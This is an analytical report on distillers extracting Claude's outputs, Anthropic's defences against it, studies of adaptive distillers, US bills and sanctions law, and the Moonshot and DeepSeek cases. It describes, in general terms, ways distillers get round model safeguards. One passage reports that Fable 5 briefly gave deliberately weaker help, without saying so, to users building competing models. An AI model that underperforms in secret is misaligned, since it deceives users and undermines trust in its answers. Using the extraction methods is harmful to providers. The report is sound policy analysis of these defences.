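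Anthropic also restricts which models and accounts can use a trace. It says older Claude models can't read traces from Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1, so a distiller can't take them to a model with weaker safeguards. On Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, only the account that produced a trace, or a linked account, can use it. This stops a banned distiller from moving its saved conversations to a new account and continuing to extract, so it also loses whatever it had not yet extracted. Bought transcripts should also lose value, because the buyer can no longer get Claude to open the encrypted part.

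These defences also burden honest developers, who edit conversations too. Programs that run long tasks often shorten the history, insert reminders, or change the available tools halfway through, and each of those edits can now cause an error. Anthropic offers its own replacements for the common cases. Programs that drop the traces instead may use significantly more tokens, presumably because Claude has to redo its thinking. Switching accounts mid-task slows the next response for the same reason. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, customers of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days unless the company expressly authorises otherwise. Whatever the purpose of the rule, stored traffic helps investigators link accounts, but some firms with strict confidentiality duties will find it hard to accept.

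### Catching distillers and charging them

Preserved thinking doesn't stop a distiller from asking Claude to write out its reasoning. To catch such requests, Anthropic relies on classifiers, which are models trained to recognise extraction attempts. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an online forum post, explains that Fable 5 launched in June with safeguards for three kinds of request: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. If a classifier flagged a request, a different Claude model answered it, so a distiller could end up training on a less capable model's answers.

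By October, the classifier had two stages and blocked extraction attempts, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. KultureGeek reports in *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* that Anthropic had its staff and outside teams attack the filters, then fixed the weaknesses they found.

Anthropic puts the classifier's false positive rate below 0.1% and calls the system "roughly as robust as those that prevent Claude from helping build bioweapons", according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. That rate would hardly bother a person typing questions, but a company whose coding agents send 5,000 requests a day could get up to five wrong refusals daily.

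Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests even if Claude produced no answer, Clubic reports in *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. The charge is meant to make it expensive for distillers to try many variations of a prompt until one gets through. Honest customers also pay when the filter blocks them by mistake, but KultureGeek adds that Anthropic charges only where it believes the filter's error rate is below 0.1%.

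Individual requests from a careful distiller can look harmless, so Anthropic also looks for similar wording, shared payment methods and similar request timing across accounts. It says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, in some cases less than two hours after a campaign began.

Account bans worked poorly earlier in the year, when Alibaba allegedly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts soon after losing the first. They should work better alongside the rules on traces, because a replacement account is now subject to preserved thinking from its first day and, on several models, can't use the old account's traces.

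The Tribune reports that Anthropic has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic through these measures. Some of that traffic probably came from the resellers' ordinary customers.

### What the October figure counts

Anthropic's 90% to 99% reduction refers to reasoning tokens. The Straits Times quotes the company as saying that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". This measure is narrower than the "data harvested" in the post's opening, and narrower still than the post's one-line description, in which Anthropic says it has reduced "the rate of distillation by more than 90%".

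Reasoning traces may be the most valuable thing to take from a model, but a distiller without them can still collect answers, finished code and records of tool use, and can ask the model to grade a student model's work. In an internal study described in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, researchers treated final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions as the baseline a distiller would already have, and tested how much more a student model learned about cyber tasks from the exact traces.

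Protecting the traces also does little against forwarding, in which DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly passed off Claude's answers as their own. Their customers wanted the answers, which Claude still gives to any account that Anthropic hasn't caught.

The figure covers only Anthropic's own platform, as KultureGeek points out. It would miss distillers who switched to GPT or Gemini models, though they might have lost very little by switching, and those who bought logs from resellers and trained on the readable parts. Anthropic says model developers and cloud platforms need to act together, in effect conceding that one company's defences can move the problem elsewhere.

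Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. If a distiller found a method the classifiers missed, the count would fall just as it would if the distiller had given up. No independent party has audited the result.

Even if the range is taken at face value, a cut of that size would still allow a large campaign. If it applied evenly to Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges, the equivalent of 1.5 million to 15 million would remain. The upper end is close to the February total for three companies combined, which Anthropic considered serious enough to accuse them publicly.

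The value of the data probably also falls by less than its volume, because a developer that could get only a tenth of the traces would concentrate on the tasks where its own model was weakest. In the terms used earlier, a 90% cut in tokens would probably reduce B by less than 90%. The cut would also raise c, because the distiller would pay for more failed requests and replace accounts more often.

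OpenAI ran an internal test in which automated attackers, adapting to the defences, tried to recover reasoning that a model had produced while answering an earlier prompt. It reports an average success rate of 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. A test avoids the main weakness of Anthropic's count, because the tester can check whether an attempt succeeded. But a distiller would look for the most effective attack, rather than an average one, and use it millions of times. Skilled people with months to spare may also find methods that an automated attacker doesn't.

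### Answers that teach less

Another approach lets the distiller collect text but makes the text bad for training. One example is antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025 and Libon and colleagues examine closely. A language model picks each token at random from a set of candidates, according to the probability it assigns to each. The defence uses a small stand-in for the distiller's model, called the student, to estimate which candidates would most harm a student trained on them, and it makes those candidates more likely to be picked. A setting called λ controls the strength of the defence. At λ = 0 the model writes normally, and as λ rises the text gets worse for the student and for everyone else.

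Libon and colleagues tested the defence with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a 3-billion-parameter student and 5,231 school maths problems. They focused on settings where the teacher still solved at least 70% of the problems. In that range, the defence lowered the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by about 20% in the original evaluation. Customers would be unlikely to accept a 20% loss on school maths from a commercial model, and the defence failed against a slightly more capable distiller.

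| What the distiller does | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| Sends each prompt once and trains on the text as it comes | Accuracy falls by about 40% |
| Cleans up the text before training | It recovers much of the loss and beats a student with no distillation |
| Also sends at least twice as many requests | It recovers almost fully at the three mildest settings |
| Also controls how each answer begins | It gains about 5 more percentage points and, with enough requests, recovers almost fully at every setting |

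A provider can't fix this by raising λ, because worse answers force honest users to ask again more often. If the teacher is right 70% of the time, an honest user needs about 1.4 tries per question on average, and more if some questions are much harder than others. When Libon and colleagues gave the distiller as many tries as an honest user would need, the student recovered almost completely at the stronger settings.

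DeepSeek's API lets customers write the opening words of a reply. Claude's API did too, but Anthropic removed the feature starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Libon and colleagues conclude that a claim about a defence means little unless it specifies how many requests the distiller can make, how many different prompts it has, and what the interface lets it send and see. They ask the developers of new defences to report results for several kinds of distiller, including ones that adapt, and to repeat the tests whenever the interface changes. They also warn that governments and legal teams that trust overly favourable test results may think a model is safer than it is.

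Few of the published defences meet this standard. In 2026, Ma and colleagues proposed rewriting traces after the model produces them, and Fang and colleagues proposed a learned adjustment to the token probabilities. Hartman and colleagues asked whether a distiller could tell that a provider had altered the text. Libon and colleagues found that all of these evaluations assumed a distiller who sends each prompt once and trains on the results without filtering them. Also in 2026, Allouah and colleagues let the student give more weight to the traces that would teach it most, and found that the defences then protected the teacher significantly less than the usual tests suggest. So the student losses that the proposals report are closer to a best case for the defender than to what a determined distiller would suffer.

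The critical experiments are also limited, covering only small models, school maths and one defence. They ignore the distiller's own computing needs, which overstates what a Chinese developer short of chips could do, although cleaning text takes very little computing. They also give the distiller the full reasoning trace, which the leading American laboratories no longer show. The results are therefore a reason for caution about defences that alter outputs, but have little bearing on encryption or preserved thinking.

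Anthropic has made at least one small change to what its models send out. Leaked source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, showed that the API had been adding descriptions of invented tools to some sessions, according to Libon and colleagues. A student model trained on those sessions would presumably learn to call tools that don't exist.

Secretly worsening answers to suspected distillers more widely would strain customers' trust, because any customer who got a bad answer could suspect the same treatment. In June, Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would silently give less effective help to people developing competing frontier models, which it estimated would affect about 0.03% of traffic (quoted in Willison, 2026). This measure was separate from the distillation safeguards, which were visible to the user. Commenters on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* say Anthropic soon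 reversed it and openly passed such requests to another model. One of them wrote that the open version produced far more false positives and had already moved him to the other model while he was checking the maths in a machine-learning preprint.

### How long a defence has to hold

Anthropic admits that it doesn't know how long its defences will withstand new techniques, Clubic reports. Libon and colleagues point to earlier work on protecting artists' images from imitation and on stopping users from talking models out of their safety rules. In both fields, researchers tested defences against attackers who didn't adapt, and adaptive attackers later broke them. Distillers have adapted too. They responded to summaries of a model's reasoning with prompts that reconstruct it, to encryption with edited conversations, and to bans with new accounts.

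Providers closed some of these gaps and distillers had to find others, so a new technique doesn't necessarily defeat the defence. The defences also differ in how easily they fail. A classifier makes a judgement, and with enough attempts someone will probably find wording that it misjudges. The checks on edited conversations and accounts look sturdier because they apply a fixed rule, so a distiller has to go around them, for instance by using accounts opened before 31 August. Anthropic has already closed that route on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

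A defence that fails occasionally can still make the data too expensive. A distiller needs about two attempts per trace at a success rate of 54%, but 500 at 0.2%. At the lower rate, a million traces would take 500 million attempts, more than three times the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in three months. At an invented price of one cent per attempt, the bill rises from about $19,000 to $5 million. A large developer could pay that, but would find it much harder to send 500 million requests without losing its accounts, since nearly all the requests would fail and the provider could study them. These figures assume that the distiller does no better than OpenAI's automated attackers. If it finds a method that works half the time, the cost drops back until the provider notices.

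Delay also hurts a distiller. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A defence that held for three months would last half of that interval, and the developer would have to postpone its training or use older data. Older data is a poor substitute if the aim is to keep up with the newest American model, and MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model suggests that it shared this view.

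Anthropic was still banning accounts and refusing traffic in the autumn, so the firms apparently still wanted to distil its models but were getting less from their attempts. In the terms used earlier, this is incapacitation, and it lasts only as long as the defences hold.

The best outside evidence that the defences have slowed anyone is a Reuters report of 26 November, carried in the same Business Times article. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, that month but had not done so. One of them said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Zhipu did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

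The explanation rests on one unnamed person, who only partly blamed the safeguards. It is plausible, because Anthropic says Zhipu tried to distil Claude while developing the earlier GLM-5.3, and the delay came soon after the new defences. But GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, which Zhipu released the same week. An increase that large can easily delay a project. Someone close to the company might also prefer to blame American safeguards rather than its engineers.

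Any delay from the safeguards would also have been short. Zhipu had still hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, about a month after the original date. The same person said the new US restrictions on overseas computing could delay the release further, into early 2027 or later.

The evidence is weaker still for Moonshot. Reuters' sources said the loss of overseas computing could lengthen the time between Moonshot's major releases from six months to a year or more. That delay was only a forecast, and the sources linked it to computing, so it can't count as an effect of the defences. Reuters nevertheless presents its findings as showing that the American companies' efforts against distillation have slowed Chinese AI development.

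## The bill in Congress and the legal routes to a penalty

Anthropic can refuse to serve distillers, but only the US government can put a firm on the Entity List or freeze its assets. It already has the legal power to do both. By mid-October 2026 it had listed no one for distillation, as Zhou noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). Of the two bills in Congress, the House bill would make officials vote on listing and let the President impose sanctions, while the Senate bill would require both listing and sanctions. Neither had become law by early December.

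### What counts as an attack

The House bill is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on 15 April with John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China. It targets the "model extraction attack", meaning the unauthorised extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The distiller must also have done at least one of the following: got around access controls, identity checks or geographic limits; used fraudulent or unauthorised credentials; or broken terms that specifically forbid training other models on the outputs.

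The bill covers only closed models with American owners. Training on GPT-oss-20b would not be an offence under it, because that model, which the September advisory included among Moonshot's sources, is open-weight.

Officials could infer the distiller's purpose from the volume and timing of its requests, their concentration on particular skills, the use of coordinated accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic relied on similar signs in February. These signs are good evidence of distillation but weaker evidence of who is doing it. The bill sets no standard of proof for attributing the traffic to a company.

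The definition also sets no minimum volume. The Shanghai researchers who trained a Qwen model on about 5,000 answers from o1 could meet it, depending on OpenAI's terms. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, objects that terms of service are private contracts that vary between providers and change often. It would limit the definition to intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction. The campaigns Anthropic describes would meet this narrower test too, so the bill's supporters would lose little by accepting it.

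The bill also covers transfer stations, which it calls "fraudulent account network providers". A foreign business qualifies if it knowingly supplies accounts to users whom the model's owner excludes because of their location. The users don't have to be distillers, so a station that sells only to Chinese students would count. The bill exempts services that merely help people reach the internet for free expression.

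But the government would look for such providers only among "entities of concern". These are foreign parties that are based in China (including Hong Kong and Macau) or Russia, answer to a company there, or carry out attacks themselves. An independent supplier elsewhere that sells forged identity documents or verified accounts might not be covered.

### From the assessment to a penalty

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the government would have to decide which entities had carried out attacks and which ran account networks. It would also have to examine their methods, any help from foreign governments, and the economic and security consequences. It would then have 30 days to report to Congress and would have to update the report annually for three years. The original text assigned the assessment to the State Department, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee moved it to Commerce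 before approving the bill 43–0, according to a follow-up memo from IAPS.

The government would also publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those it found to have conducted or directed attacks in the past year. Each name could stay online for up to five years. The list itself would impose no restrictions, though banks and customers might treat it as a warning. Officials could not publish a laboratory's confidential information without the laboratory's permission, so the list might show little of the evidence against those it names. The Center for Data Innovation wants stronger rules of evidence for the list, and the date errors in the September advisory suggest that they are needed.

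The End-User Review Committee, the interagency body that handles other Entity List decisions, would have to vote on listings within 210 days of enactment, but it could vote no. As the bill is worded, the vote covers only firms that attacked, or helped others attack, after the government had completed its first assessment. If that assessment took the full 180 days, officials would have 30 days to detect a new campaign, attribute it and vote. The bill doesn't require another vote after that, so a distiller could avoid the only required vote by pausing for a month.

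This may be a drafting accident. Joe Khawam of the Law Reform Institute, in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, reads the clause as covering the entities identified through the assessment process and does not mention the cut-off. One advantage of the cut-off, if it is real, is that a firm that stopped in time would not face the vote over its old campaigns.

Blocking sanctions would have no such cut-off. The President could block any entity that the government identified, for past or current attacks, and could block account resellers, but would not have to block anyone.

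### The Senate version and the defence bill

Senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the Senate counterpart on 5 August with Tim Scott and Catherine Cortez Masto. The bill, S. 5252, is the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act. Hagerty's office, in *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), described the bill's aim as deterrence. Its definitions closely follow the House bill's, but its penalties are much less flexible.

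| | House bill (H.R. 8283) | Senate bill (S. 5252) |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Committee must vote, and may decline to list | BIS must list every identified distiller, and resellers that helped |
| Conduct that counts for listing | Attacks after the first assessment | Past and current attacks |
| Related companies | Committee considers affiliates, at 50% ownership | BIS must also list subsidiaries, at 50% ownership |
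| Blocking sanctions | President may impose them | President must impose them |
| Waiver | None needed | President certifies that it serves the national interest and explains why to Congress |
| Warning before a penalty | None | None |
| Procedure for getting off the Entity List | None | None |

The defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes every year, is the most likely way for either text to become law. In June Huizenga offered his bill as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), the House's draft of the defence bill. The House passed its version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. H.R. 8283 does not appear to have had its own floor vote. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still urged Congress to pass it.

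In November, lawmakers circulated texts for the final defence bill that included provisions from the BLADE Act, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 4 December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had approved including three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. She did not name BLADE, and leaders had yet to release the final text. If they leave the distillation bills out, both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Both bills have had bipartisan support, so the new Democratic majorities might not be an obstacle.

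The three chip bills could weaken the threat of a listing even if BLADE fails. One would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and is also meant to keep Chinese AI firms from renting advanced chips abroad. These limits would apply to firms whether or not they distilled, so they would reduce L in the earlier inequality.

### Penalties that need no new law

BIS could already add a company to the Entity List for distilling AI models under its existing standard. According to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, a House China committee report in April called on lawmakers to have Commerce evaluate DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for listing. H.R. 8283 would add a deadline and a public record, but little legal authority.

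Blocking sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law. The President must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and can then freeze property and forbid transactions connected with that threat. Both bills would use IEEPA, so the President would still have to declare an emergency. Khawam notes that the evidence behind IEEPA sanctions and Entity listings is often classified. This makes the penalties hard to challenge in court but also hard for outsiders to assess.

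The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 is narrower, covering foreigners who knowingly commit or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft seriously threatens national security or the economy. For a company, the President chooses at least five penalties, and the options include blocking its property and adding it to the Entity List. The act also applies to chief executives and directors. The government first used it on 24 February 2026, against a Russian broker of hacking tools over software stolen from an American company. The act fits that conventional theft of secret code more easily than it fits distillation.

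American law protects information as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't have it. An answer that Claude sends to any paying customer hardly qualifies, while a reasoning trace that Anthropic encrypts is a much better candidate. The hardest case is the model's overall ability, which a distiller might partly reconstruct from millions of answers that are not secret individually. The distiller could call this reverse engineering, which trade secret law allows. The laboratory could reply that the distiller lied about who it was to get an account, and that misrepresentation is an improper way to obtain a secret.

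IAPS wants Congress to settle the point by deeming that anyone identified as a distiller or account reseller has taken part in significant trade secret theft. It says this would "help make sanctions" under the 2022 act available, which suggests that it doesn't consider current law a safe basis for them. The laboratories' own defences may already strengthen a trade secret case, because the more a provider does to hide its models' reasoning traces, the easier they are to call secret. The forwarding allegations fit such a case poorly because they concern ordinary answers.

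### Whether answering a prompt is an export

When someone in Beijing sends Claude a prompt, the model stays on its server and only text crosses the border. If BIS treated that text as a controlled item, Anthropic would need a licence to answer a listed firm's prompts.

Congress has faced a similar question over rented chips, which also stay where they are while a foreign customer uses them. Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, describes the Remote Access Security Act, a House-passed bill that would let Commerce require licences for remote access to controlled equipment. Lawmakers evidently thought Commerce needed clearer authority. But that bill concerns hardware, and treating access to a model the same way would take a further step. H.R. 8283 does not take that step, because it defines "export", "reexport" and "in-country transfer" but never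 uses the terms in an operative provision.

Commerce can also act on individual models, as it did in June 2026 with an order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That order doesn't settle how the general rules treat prompts sent to other models.

Even a clear rule would do little against concealed campaigns. A distiller that hides behind a transfer station is already breaking Anthropic's terms and would presumably evade an export rule the same way. The rule would have more effect on cloud companies and American resellers, because it would give them a legal reason to check their customers.

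### Subsidiaries and the Affiliates Rule

A listed group can keep buying through a subsidiary that BIS hasn't named. The Affiliates Rule, with its 50% ownership test, was meant to close this gap. It would have affected many businesses that had never appeared on a list and required exporters to investigate who owned their customers.

The government suspended the rule for one year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. The rule was due to take effect again on 10 November 2026 unless BIS extended the suspension. It will matter less for distillers if either bill passes, because both bills have their own provisions on related companies. The House bill refers to "affiliates", which could include a parent as well as a subsidiary, while the Senate bill mentions only subsidiaries. For a laboratory inside a large group, such as Alibaba's Qwen, this difference could determine whether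 the government lists only the research unit or the whole company.

### What the White House promised in April

The memo NSTM-4, which Michael Kratsios signed on 23 April, was more cautious than the headline of the Associated Press report on it, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026). According to Khawam, the memo commits the administration to telling American AI companies what it knows about distillers and their tactics, helping those companies coordinate, developing best practices with them, and exploring "a range of measures to hold foreign actors accountable".

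The first three help with defence, but the memo leaves a legal problem unsolved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are competitors, and their lawyers worry that sharing information about distillers could break antitrust law. Khawam's organisation has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance like their 2014 policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information.

The fourth commitment is the only one about penalties. As IAPS complains, the memo does not name a legal authority the administration intends to use or a plan for enforcement. It also leaves out chip exports and rented computing. A developer reading it could not tell what would trigger a penalty or how severe it would be. The State Department reportedly followed up on 24 April by sending Beijing a formal message and telling its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

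### The case for penalties and the reply to it

Khawam and IAPS both argue that laboratories currently have too little to lose from distillation. Khawam says Chinese laboratories gain a great deal from it while risking little, and that private defences cannot change this. He proposes that the government escalate in phases, first putting the laboratories on the Entity List, then building a sanctions programme under IEEPA with intermediate measures, and using full blocking if necessary. Penalties against resellers and other facilitators would follow. He accepts that American cloud companies would have to screen their customers, and that blocking would cause difficulties for American businesses that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. The Treasury and Commerce would need to give these businesses time and licences to adjust.

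In Khawam's view, a penalty works best when the President is free to withhold it. A laboratory that stopped its campaigns, gave up its fraudulent accounts and made commitments that the US government could verify might avoid the penalty. A mandatory sanction would leave the President nothing to bargain with. Khawam was writing about the House bill, months before senators introduced the BLADE Act, but his argument is a strong objection to that Act. Its waiver helps only a little, because the President would have to defend each exception to Congress.

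In *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, published by Lawfare in reply to Khawam's original March proposal, Sun (2026) argues that export controls encourage the behaviour they are meant to stop. Controls make foreign chips scarce, so Chinese firms depend more on domestic computing, which their government subsidises. That dependence gives them a stronger reason to pursue the state's goals. To meet those goals, they acquire capabilities wherever they can, including by distilling American models, and Washington responds with tighter controls.

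Beijing's Yizhuang development zone refunds 40% of a firm's computing costs if it uses domestic chips and 30% if it doesn't, and Hangzhou offers 30% and 20%. These rates show that local governments steer firms towards Chinese chips, but not that the subsidies cause distillation. Sun admits that it is unresolved whether firms distil because of the incentive system or simply because American models are easy to reach. Elon Musk's admission that xAI used OpenAI's outputs supports the second explanation, since xAI doesn't receive these subsidies.

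Sun replies that the loop operates whatever the original motive. That may be true of dependence on domestic chips, but if subsidies don't drive distillation, tighter controls won't necessarily increase it through subsidies. Chip scarcity provides a more direct route. Distillation saves a developer's own chips, as CNAS points out, so the data is worth more when chips are scarcer. In the terms used earlier, chip controls may raise B, and they lower L by moving firms onto Chinese suppliers.

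Both effects come from controls already in force. A penalty that a firm can still avoid pushes it less towards Chinese chips, though a nervous firm may start moving early. Sun's argument is therefore stronger against broad chip bans, and against listings BIS has already made, than against a credible threat. He also accepts that enforcement can deter specific illegal acts, among which he counts running fraudulent API accounts. He claims that firms would then look for capability elsewhere, perhaps through their own research or open models. That outcome would still be a success for an American laboratory that wants the copying to stop.

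Khawam's evidence is also incomplete. He infers that distillation is valuable from the scale and persistence of the campaigns, but concedes that the public record doesn't show how much any particular laboratory relies on it. He also gives no example of a penalty that changed the behavior of a similar firm. His argument about discretion is good reasoning about incentives, but it assumes that firms will believe both the threat of a penalty and the promise to withhold it.

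### Making the penalty depend on what a firm does next

The Senate bill would give a developer that has never distilled a strong reason not to start, but one that has already distilled would gain little by stopping, because it would face a mandatory penalty anyway. The House bill's vote, read literally, would give past distillers more reason to change. The probabilities below are invented. As in the earlier example, L is 400 and the firm's net gain from distilling is 50.

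| Rule | Firm | Chance of penalty if it distils | Chance if it refrains | Extra expected penalty | Does it refrain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory penalty for past attacks | Has already distilled | 0.80 | 0.75 | 20 | No |
| Mandatory penalty for past attacks | Has never distilled | 0.80 | 0.05 | 300 | Yes |
| Vote on new attacks only | Has already distilled | 0.40 | 0.10 | 120 | Yes |

The third rule deters a firm that has already distilled with half the chance of punishment, because the firm can still affect whether it is punished. But an amnesty lets a firm distil freely until the cut-off and keep what it gained. It would also need repeated votes, so that a firm could not wait out a single month.

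Published criteria would make the difference between those two chances clearer to the firm. Both bills partly do this by defining an attack, but breaking a provider's terms can meet the definition, however small the volume. A developer could not tell from the text whether giving up fake accounts would satisfy the US government or whether it also had to punish a researcher who bought a few transcripts. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes another House bill, introduced on 22 October, that would have NIST and American industry agree on a definition of distillation attacks. That bill concerns voluntary standards, so its definition might not match the one used for penalties.

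Neither bill requires a private warning. The government could send a firm a notice describing the traffic it had attributed to the firm, the deadline for stopping, and the penalty for missing that deadline. An innocent firm could then respond before its name became public, and managers who hadn't known about a campaign could end it. But a guilty firm would learn something about how investigators had found it and would have time to move its money.

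Commerce can also penalise a company's conduct by withdrawing licences. Lau and colleagues report that by May Commerce had approved the sale of 75,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Alibaba. Commerce could have made delivery depend on an end to distillation. But none of the chips it had approved for Chinese buyers had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped sending its H200 chips to China, so Commerce may have little to withhold for now.

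The clearest gap in both bills is the lack of a way off the list. Removal from the Entity List still requires a unanimous committee vote. The BLADE Act would let the President waive a listing, but on the basis of the national interest rather than the firm's behaviour. The 2022 intellectual property act is better designed because its sanctions end once the President certifies to Congress that the offender is no longer engaged in the theft. Congress could apply that test to distillers and require a review after, say, a year without a new finding against the firm.

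Someone would still have to establish that the firm had stopped distilling. The laboratories hold most of the logs, but they compete with the firms they would be clearing. A year without detected distillation might also mean that the firm had found a better way to hide it. An independent examiner with access to several laboratories' records, and ideally to the firm's training data, could give a more reliable answer, but a Chinese company might find it hard to get Beijing's permission for such an examination.

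## Moonshot AI and DeepSeek: listings threatened but not made

In the summer of 2026, US officials prepared to put DeepSeek on the Entity List but held back, then threatened Moonshot with a listing and financial sanctions. They do not appear to have penalised either company by early December. In November, BIS instead restricted the overseas chips that Chinese developers rent. That rule could hurt Moonshot badly, but it applies to every Chinese developer, including any that has never distilled an American model.

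### The shelved listing and the July threat

The case for listing DeepSeek rested on military grounds. In *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, Collins (2026) reported on 18 June that the White House had held back from listing the company to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The US added no Chinese firms to the list ahead of a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

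This gave DeepSeek little reason to connect a listing with distillation. If the White House had gone ahead, DeepSeek would have been penalized even if it had stopped distilling months earlier. DeepSeek was not listed, and according to Anthropic, it made over 12 million exchanges with Claude in two weeks of July.

Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July and said it had narrowed the gap with Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading systems, according to UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought Nvidia Blackwell access in Europe*. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop K3. TechCentral reports that he accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for large-scale distillation and switching access methods to avoid detection. He also said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300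 chips and had used such servers in Thailand, probably to train its models.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then wrote on X that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" if Chinese firms' covert, industrial-scale distillation amounts to theft. Khaleej Times dates the post to 23 July.

Bessent's threat was more specific than the April memo because it named the penalties and tied them to conduct. But he set no deadline and didn't explain when distillation counts as theft. Kratsios had already accused Moonshot of the conduct in question, so the company could not tell whether stopping would still help it avoid the penalties. The threat was probably more useful as a warning to developers that nobody had yet accused.

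Moonshot told China's *National Business Daily* that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. Even if that is true, Moonshot could have collected Claude's outputs. On 27 July, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism", said the allegations had no factual or legal basis, and promised "all necessary measures" if the US caused substantive harm to Chinese interests. US and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu that month, but China made no concrete commitment.

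Zhou found no listing for distillation by 15 October. When Reuters asked the Commerce Department about the subject on 17 November, the department referred it to earlier statements, including Bessent's, according to Khaleej Times. That would be an odd answer if Commerce had since listed someone. VOA's account of the pressures on Moonshot and Zhipu, from early December, mentions no such penalty either. (Zhipu had been on the Entity List since 2025, before the distillation accusations.)

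### Whether Kimi K3 could have learned from Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. The model went out of service on 12 June and returned on 1 July. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Unless Moonshot had unusual access, it could have collected Fable 5's answers for only about three days in June and 15 in July.

Three days is enough to collect a useful amount of data. Anthropic counted an average of about 250,000 exchanges a day between Moonshot and all Claude models from May to July. If Moonshot had sent all of that traffic to Fable 5, it would have made 750,000 exchanges in the three days before the suspension. At the number of tokens per exchange implied by Nathan Lambert's estimate for the February campaigns, these would contain between 7 and 19 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the fine-tuning set for DeepSeek's R1 contained 6.4 billion. Moonshot would have had to redirect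 its traffic almost immediately, but MiniMax had reportedly made a similar switch within a day.

Some of those answers would not have come from Fable 5, because Anthropic launched it with a classifier that passed suspected distillation requests to a different Claude model. Moonshot's dataset could therefore have mixed answers from both models.

The short time before K3's release limits how Moonshot could have used the data. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher, told VOA that training has two main stages: pretraining, which builds a model's basic capabilities and takes a great deal of computing power, and post-training, which refines how the model performs particular tasks and is where distilled data matters most. Because K3 is a large model released in mid-July, its pretraining was almost certainly finished or well advanced before Fable 5 existed.

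Moonshot had about five weeks to filter the June data and fine-tune K3 on it, which is feasible. It had at most two weeks, including testing, for any data it collected in July. It could also have used Fable 5 to grade K3's attempts during reinforcement learning, but it would have been without this grader for 19 days partway through.

Kratsios's claim is therefore possible if he meant that Fable 5's outputs improved K3 late in its training. The dates make it very unlikely that Fable 5 accounts for most of what K3 can do. Older Claude models could have contributed more, since Anthropic had attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot by February.

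The government has not published its evidence, but outsiders can partly test Kratsios's claim because K3 is an open-weight model. They could run K3 on their own machines and compare its answers with those of Fable 5 and older Claude models, using prompts on which the Claude models differ from one another. If K3 resembled Fable 5 more than the older models, that would support the claim. A general resemblance to Claude could be explained equally well by earlier distillation or by training on Claude's writing from the public internet.

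Testing K3 through Moonshot's own service would be less reliable. Anthropic says Moonshot passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's, which would make K3 look like Claude even if it had not been trained on Claude's answers.

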